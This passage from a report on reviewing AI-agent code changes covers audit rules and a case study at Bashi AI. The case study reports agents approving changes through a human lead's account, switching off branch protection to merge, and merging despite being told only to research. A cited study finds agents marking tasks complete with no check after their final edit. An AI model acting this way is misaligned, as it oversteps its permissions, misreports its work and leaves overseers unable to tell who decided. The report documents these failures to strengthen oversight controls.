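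Making fewer changes is the remedy that takes the least effort and is the easiest to overlook. In the same survey, 26% said that at least half the changes they review address something unimportant or unnecessary. A product manager who declines such a task saves both the author's and the reviewer's time. At Google, according to figures in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), an average change takes about 60 minutes of active attention between being sent for review and being submitted. Some of that time is the same regardless of the change's size, so splitting one change into ten can increase the total work.

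Slow coding used to restrict how many changes were waiting for review, and a limit on open changes restores some of that restraint. The limit has to match the reviewers' capacity. If each of the example firm's 200 engineers could have two agent-written changes waiting for review, up to 400 could be open at once, or four days' work for a pool that reviews 100 a day. A limit of two per team would allow 50, or half a day's work. Urgent fixes need a way round the limit, and the firm should count lines as well as changes so that nobody avoids it by combining five changes into one.

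There is little evidence on such limits. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes the closest case, a small team at the company. The team had noticed that whoever was reviewing tended to stay a reviewer, because colleagues waiting for approval started more work and sent it over. In February 2026, it decided that at least one teammate would review each plan before an agent wrote any code, and that everyone would review the larger plans. Members felt that they knew more about one another's work and that their pace did not drop, though the team published no measurements. The team later relaxed the rule because many tasks were too simple to justify a shared plan.

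Better evidence helps most when it shows reviewers something they would otherwise have to investigate. For the shop's tax fix, a table of old and new totals for ten invoices could save the reviewer half an hour. A long description written by the agent may save no time, because the reviewer has to check whether it is true. The author should also be able to explain the change. In the survey, 24% said that at least half the time, the author can't explain or justify a change.

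Adding reviewers can shorten waits quickly. At 95 arrivals, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cuts the average time from 96 minutes to 32. But *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which a reviewer's familiarity with the code was among the strongest predictors of how many defects they found. A reviewer borrowed from the mobile team may therefore clear the billing queue but miss faults in the code. They are more useful if they take over routine reviews, so that the billing engineers have more time for payment changes.

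Of the available remedies, moving changes to a lighter approval tier allows the most extra volume but also removes the most oversight. The firm should therefore try the other remedies first, and move a class of changes to a lighter tier only when its track record would justify the move even if reviewers had no backlog.

### Signs that people approve without examining

"People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review," one engineer told the researchers behind *Level Up!*. In their survey, 35% said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. Most people won't admit this to a manager, so a firm has to look for signs of it:

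- Approval takes about as long for 600 changed lines as for six.
- One person approves a dozen changes in a few minutes, often just before a release or at the end of the day.
- A reviewer hasn't returned a change or asked a question for months.
- Newcomers to a part of the code get faster approvals than the people who maintain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found this pattern among AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects.
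- Reviewers write fewer comments for each thousand lines of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found such a decline across 224 organisations.

All of these can have innocent causes. Comments per thousand lines also fall when an agent has already fixed the small mistakes, or when agents write longer code. A reviewer may have discussed a change for an hour before approving it in ten seconds. The example firm's policy board reads ten merged changes at each meeting, and it could choose five of them from the changes that were approved fastest for their size.

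Approvals without reading are often a sign that reviewers have too much to review. Testers who faced repeated permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. When someone approves work without reading it, it's better to ask first how many reviews they had that day than to blame them, because reviewers who expect blame will leave the page open for longer or add a meaningless comment to look as if they had read the work.

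### Measures to watch together

A firm needs at least five measures, because each can improve while review gets worse:

| Measure | What it should show | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Whether reviewers keep up | It falls when people stop reading, or when more changes skip review |
| Active review time | How much attention a change gets | An open page is not a reader, and good evidence shortens honest reviews |
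| Rejection rate, including changes sent back | Whether reviewers ever say no | It falls when authors check their work better, and rises when agents submit careless attempts |
| Revert rate | How many bad changes the team undid | It misses faults that a team repairs with a new change or turns off with a flag |
| Incidents | Harm that reached production | They rise with volume, appear late and are too few for small teams to see a trend |

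Switching agents can also change the revert rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents with the same baseline and found that the odds of a revert ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. Active review time and rejections are most useful when the firm reports them by tier and by size of change, because a growing share of small fixes will lower both.

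Suppose the shop's average waiting time falls from 96 minutes to 24 within a month. Active review time falls from 12 minutes to four and the rejection rate from 8% to 2%, while reverts stay at 1%. The shorter wait doesn't show by itself that review has improved. Together, the four figures could mean that authors now attach good evidence and fix their mistakes before asking for review, or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. An engineer who hasn't seen the earlier reviews can test this by examining 30 of the approved changes. If that engineer would have sent back three of them, a true rejection rate of 2% is unlikely, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain three or more rejections only about 2% of the time.

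The firm should also decide in advance what happens when the review queue gets too long. For example, if the average wait stays above half a day for a week, teams stop giving agents new work that needs review until the backlog has cleared, and engineers use the time to review. Lowering tiers during a backlog would shorten the queue, but nobody would be sure whether the changes were safe enough to go without review.

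## Keeping records that show who decided

Waiting times and rejection rates help a firm judge its reviewers as a group, but an auditor usually picks one change, perhaps from ten months ago, and asks who approved it and whether the tests had passed when it was approved. If agents wrote the change, reviewed it and submitted the approval, the firm may have complete records and still be unable to say who approved it.

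### What auditors and regulators ask

SOC 2 is an audit report on how a service company protects its customers' systems and data. The American accountants' body, the AICPA, publishes the criteria as *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). Under criterion CC8.1, as quoted in *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019), a firm authorizes, tests, approves and documents changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". That includes a script that corrects old invoices as well as a pull request.

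The criterion leaves the method to the firm. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, guidance revised in 2022 stresses segregation of duties in testing as well as in approval. But this guidance consists of "points of focus", and the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) notes that a firm's controls don't have to address all of them to satisfy a criterion. The firm describes its own control, and the auditor tests whether the firm followed it. A firm that promises human review of every change but lets an agent approve some of them isn't following its own control, a problem it could have avoided by promising less.

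Financial reporting controls are stricter about who can do what. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the US to assess these controls every year. Auditors look at who can change the software behind the accounts, because someone who can both write and release a change could alter the figures alone. An agent that can use both a developer's login and a reviewer's can write a change and approve it, even though the access list still shows two people.

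The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), regulates AI systems according to their use. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign competent overseers and to retain any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The Act's high-risk lists don't include coding agents as such, but they do include credit scoring. A firm that has an agent write a credit-scoring system therefore needs procedures for managing changes to that system, including changes the agent makes. Even a firm that the Act clearly covers can't look up how much oversight is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

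Sources disagree about whether the Bank of Thailand's 2025 AI policy is binding. Kang reads it as requiring human participation or oversight whenever a financial firm uses AI for a strategic function, such as approving credit or opening accounts. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls it voluntary. A Thai bank should ask the regulator which reading is correct. Kang also applies the policy to agents that write the software for credit and similar decisions, as well as to AI that helps make them, but no regulator has confirmed that it covers those agents.

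Singapore's guidance fits coding agents best. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology authority, IMDA, advises firms to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, manage agents' identities so that their actions can be traced, and audit human oversight regularly. The May 2026 version adds that firms can monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work. The law firm CMS, in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes the framework as a best-practice guide.

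The dates for the EU's rules in this table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*:

| Requirement | Whom it binds | When | Bearing on coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Firms that choose a SOC 2 audit, often because customers ask for one | The period the audit covers | Any change in scope, whoever wrote it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley controls | Companies listed in the US | Now | Changes to software behind the accounts |
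| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses (Annex III), 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | None, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | The same dates | The same |
| Bank of Thailand policy | Financial firms in Thailand, if it is mandatory | Since September 2025 | Only on Kang's reading |
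| Singapore's framework | Nobody | First published in January 2026 | Direct advice on approvals and identities |

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

The London startup Bashi AI builds a credit-analysis platform that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents. Its engineering team was Adam Manji, the technical lead, and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Most used Manji's own GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection.

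The firm chose a simple control to show its auditor. A change could enter the main branch or production only with a passing run of a required test and an approval from an account other than the author's.

Manji then checked how well the records supported this control. The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents had worked on 657 of them (84%), judging by explicit markers or by the account that opened them. Manji matched each approval or merge command in saved transcripts of the agents' sessions to the event that followed it in GitHub's records. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were correct.

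From 3 October, the platform enforced the control without interruption. Over the next two weeks, 263 changes merged into the main branch, not counting automatic updates of outside software, and all had the required approval and test. For 192 of them, the approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted all 71 of those approvals. In 57 of these cases, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work.

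An auditor who sampled 25 of the 263 merges would expect to pick about seven of these. On GitHub, each would look like one colleague approving another's work.

### What the 71 approvals leave open

Manji did make the decision in some of the 71 cases and only had an agent send the approval, as a director might have an assistant do. In other cases, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look for problems. Nobody recorded which cases were which, so nobody can now tell how many changes were approved without a human decision.

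The other 192 approvals do not prove that people reviewed the changes themselves, either. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post, usually after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line." Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so could not check how often agents also submitted the engineers' approvals.

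The same engineer approved two changes in mid-October on condition that someone correct a misleading figure. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the correction. A reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead, because the gate only checks whether an approval exists.

### A test of the evidence behind a merge

Manji's test takes one merged pull request at a time and uses only the platform's own records:

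1. Find the final version of the change, meaning the last commit before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that version, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
3. List the runs of the required test on that version that started before the merge, and take the most recent. It must have passed, and finished, before the merge.
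4. Count the evidence as valid only if both the approval and the test meet these conditions.

Suppose Ana has an agent fix the online shop's tax rounding, and Ben reviews the fix. Here are two possible histories:

| Time | Valid record | Invalid record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana's account submits version A | Ana's account submits version A |
| 10:08 | The test passes on A | The test passes on A |
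| 10:40 | Ben's account approves A | Ben's account approves A |
| 10:44 | | The agent adds an edit, which makes version B |
| 10:46 | A merges | B merges |
| 10:54 | | The test passes on B |

The second record fails on both counts because Ben approved version A, but version B was merged, and the test on B finished eight minutes after the merge. Anyone who glanced at the pull request that afternoon would still see an approval and a passed test. B turned out to work, but that doesn't fix the record, because nobody knew it when B was merged.

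Branch protection can prevent the second history by cancelling Ben's approval and making the merge wait for the new test. The separate calculation finds the merges where protection was off or did not apply. Running it on all 786 pull requests took on the order of a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a firm could run it every night.

Before the team adopted the rule, 103 of 391 merges (26%) passed the test. Most of the failures were due to approvals, since the required check had passed in time on 379 of the 391 merges. In the first five days after the team adopted the rule, 41 of 59 merges passed. Once enforcement stayed on, 267 of 273 passed, including all 263 merges into the main branch.

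But even the valid record does not prove that Ben decided anything. The test checks only the account, the version and the order of events, so the record would be identical if an agent had used Ben's login at 10:40.

### Where the gate did not hold

Some of Bashi's failures happened because agents suspended enforcement. During a five-day urgent security repair at the end of September, they repeatedly switched it off for a merge and restored it straight afterwards. They could do this because the account that gave approvals also controlled the protection settings. In that period, 17 changes entered the main branch or production without valid evidence, all but one under a recorded emergency. Thirteen got an approval later and four never did.

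One failure occurred on 1 October, while enforcement was off. A merge script checked a general status instead of the required test and logged four merges as passing. In three cases the test had failed, and in the fourth no run had started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the changes may have been sound. The team corrected the script the tool used to read results, but anyone who had relied on the firm's change log would have believed that all four had passed.

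The remaining gap was in branches that the control did not protect. Agents had divided a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one before. On 14 October, one session merged seven of them into one another in 58 seconds. Six of the seven were merged using approvals of earlier versions, before any test of the new version had started. This broke no rule, because the control covered only the main branch and production, and the combined change was approved and tested again before it reached the main branch. However, that last approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the record doesn't show how closely the reviewer read them.

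Written instructions did not prevent unwanted actions. In August, Manji told an agent only to do research and report, but it merged two pull requests. The team later saved 45 corrections as standing rules for its agents, but had no technical controls to enforce 35 of them.

The study covers one firm with three engineers, where enforcement was steady for two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to report and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. GitHub's audit log was not available on the firm's plan, so the history of the protection settings comes from the transcripts and a change log that agents helped write. No auditor has tested the evidence. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to look at changes that reached production and to mistake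 the approvals on those 43 for the technical lead's.

These weaknesses would make the study a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is. They matter less for its main point, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a gate can work exactly as configured and still leave it unknown who made the decision.

### Which account acted and who decided

Research on public repositories covers far more changes, but in much less depth. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Young Jo Chung and Safwat Hassan classified 29,585 pull request histories from five coding tools by which account started the work and which merged it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started over 95% with Claude Code and OpenAI's tools. People did nearly all the merging with all five tools, and automated accounts did only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

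A person had already reviewed 33 of those 54, and the other 21 have no recorded review. Chung and Hassan treat 21 as an upper limit on the number of merges that agents decided by themselves. They consider the true number plausibly lower, because a person may have configured the platform to merge anything that passed its tests.

The limit holds only if agents use their own accounts. The study counted an account as an agent's if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin". At Bashi, agent sessions issued the command for at least 262 of the 317 merges that the lead's account made from 28 September on. The study's method would normally count all 317 as made by a human. The same problem may explain part of the difference between the tools, since an agent had opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests from the Bashi lead's account that Manji could check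 against transcripts.

Over 90% of the histories come from the second and third quarters of 2025, and the study counts a 30-second glance as a review, the same as a careful reading. It is therefore good evidence that tools differ in how they use accounts, but weak evidence of how often people decide.

Chung and Hassan also distinguish endorsement, which is a person's acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is in use. Firms tend to merge the two, but a team can be accountable for code that nobody endorsed. The firm needs a record of both for auditors.

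### Remedies, and how far anyone has tried them

Most of the remedies for Bashi's problem are cheap, and almost none has a track record:

| Remedy | What it would change | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | People can tell an agent's action from a colleague's | Bashi had not tried it. Manji cites another project that switched in October 2026 |
| Approvals that only people can give | An agent can comment, but its approval does not count | Not tried at Bashi |
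| Protection settings out of agents' reach | An agent can't suspend the rule it works under | Not tried at Bashi |
| Decision records | Someone can later find out who decided and why | Not tried at Bashi |
| A full log of emergency changes | An auditor can tell an exception from a violation | Partly tried. Bashi logged its emergency, but the log contained errors |
| Merge tools that read the required test itself | A failed test can't pass as a success | In use at Bashi since the error of 1 October |
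| A scheduled test of the evidence | The firm finds its own gaps before the auditor does | Run once, for the study |

An agent with its own GitHub account could still approve a colleague's change, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners. The agent must also be unable to use a code owner's login, so a separate account helps very little if the agent runs on a laptop where a code owner is signed in.

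Protection settings are a practical problem in a small team, where the platform's administrator is often also a reviewer and the main user of agents. That person can keep a separate account for administration and never sign in to it on a machine where agents run.

Labels on agents' work are less useful for showing who decided. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, the Linux kernel asks contributors to label AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" tag. At Bashi, some sessions added such labels and others didn't, so a missing label didn't show that the work was done without AI. LLVM bans agents from acting in its project spaces without human approval, according to the same paper, but a label naming the tool would not show whether anyone had given that approval.

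Bashi provides some evidence for one existing control, the automatic cancelling of approvals when a change is edited. From 28 September on, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and 83 of these got a new approval of the final version before merging. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only new material was work already on the main branch. One engineer described the effort of approving an unaltered change again as "close to zero", which means the control takes little work but also suggests that the second approval adds little.

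An emergency log should record who suspended the rule and why, which changes went through, when the rule took effect again, and who reviewed the changes afterwards. Manji expects an auditor to distinguish late approval under a recorded emergency procedure from no approval. The platform should write the log automatically, because Bashi's own log repeated the merge script's mistake. At the example firm, the log would also list each use of the on-call engineer's emergency authority.

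Three days after the study period ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account. The firm planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in its description for the auditor.

### What signed records prove

Some firms will look to software supply-chain tools for a stronger record. SLSA is a framework for showing where software came from and how it was built. Manji notes that SLSA's draft rules for source code require two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch. In the related in-toto system, whoever carries out a step, such as building or testing, signs a statement of its inputs and outputs.

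These records can prove that the program in production came from a particular version of the code, and that nobody replaced it between two recorded steps. This is useful to a firm like ResortPass, which builds its program a second time for production. The records also prove that somebody with a certain key signed each statement, but not that the key's owner was present. If an agent signs with Ben's key, the signature is valid and carries Ben's name. The records also don't show that Ben understood the change or that the change was right. A signed authorization like the one in Kang's strictest tier has the same limits.

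Agents' own reports are a weak substitute for these records. In *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), two Intel engineers examined 45 coding-agent sessions. They estimate that about 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Agents marked 322 tasks as complete after making edits, and 58% of those tasks had no such check between the edit and the mark. The code may still have worked, but marking a task complete was not evidence that it did.

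Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that stores the events of a session in a chain. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks every later link. In their tests, the chain took up a fifth of the space of the raw transcripts and revealed tampering. However, it can't reveal whether an entry was false when the system stored it. Somebody also has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or a person who controlled the whole chain could change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints to hide the change.

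### A decision record for the tax fix

The online shop doesn't need any of these systems to record who decided. It needs a short entry for each approval, which the platform can mostly fill in:

| Field | Entry for the tax fix | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact commit that merged | Platform |
| Decided by | Ben, deputy code owner for billing | Ben's own account, which no agent can use |
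| Examined | Old and new totals on ten invoices, the lines that calculate tax, and how to turn the change off | Ben |
| Relied on | An agent's review of the other lines, and the required test | Ben, with links from the platform |
| Carried out by | The release agent, acting on Ben's approval | Platform |
| Exceptions | None | Platform |

The entry for what Ben relied on is easy to leave out, but it keeps anyone from assuming that Ben read every line before approving. Manji likewise recommends that a team define what a person asserts by approving.

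Agents must not be able to write the decision themselves. An agent that can fill in "Decided by: Ben" can do so whether or not Ben has seen the change, so the approval has to come from Ben's own account. The agent may prepare the summary and add its session number. If the policy board has let an agent approve a class of changes alone, the entry names the rule that allows this and the agent's version, and leaves out any reviewer who wasn't involved.

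At the example firm, about 360 changes a week are above the lightest tier. If the person who approves each one spends a minute on the entry, the records take a total of six hours a week across 200 engineers. Farrag and Saber found no record in vendors' documentation that shows whether users did the checks required of them, so the firm can't expect to get this information from its tools later.

The firm also has to save records before the tools delete them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, which is why Manji had none from before 14 September. GitHub shows the current protection settings but not the earlier ones, so the firm should export each change as it happens. If a SOC 2 audit covers a year, the firm has to keep that whole year's records until the auditor has finished.

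Keeping every transcript for that long could expose passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like these in 16 of their 45 sessions. The firm can keep the decision records in full and store transcripts only for changes in its strictest tier, after removing secrets from the transcripts and limiting who may read them.
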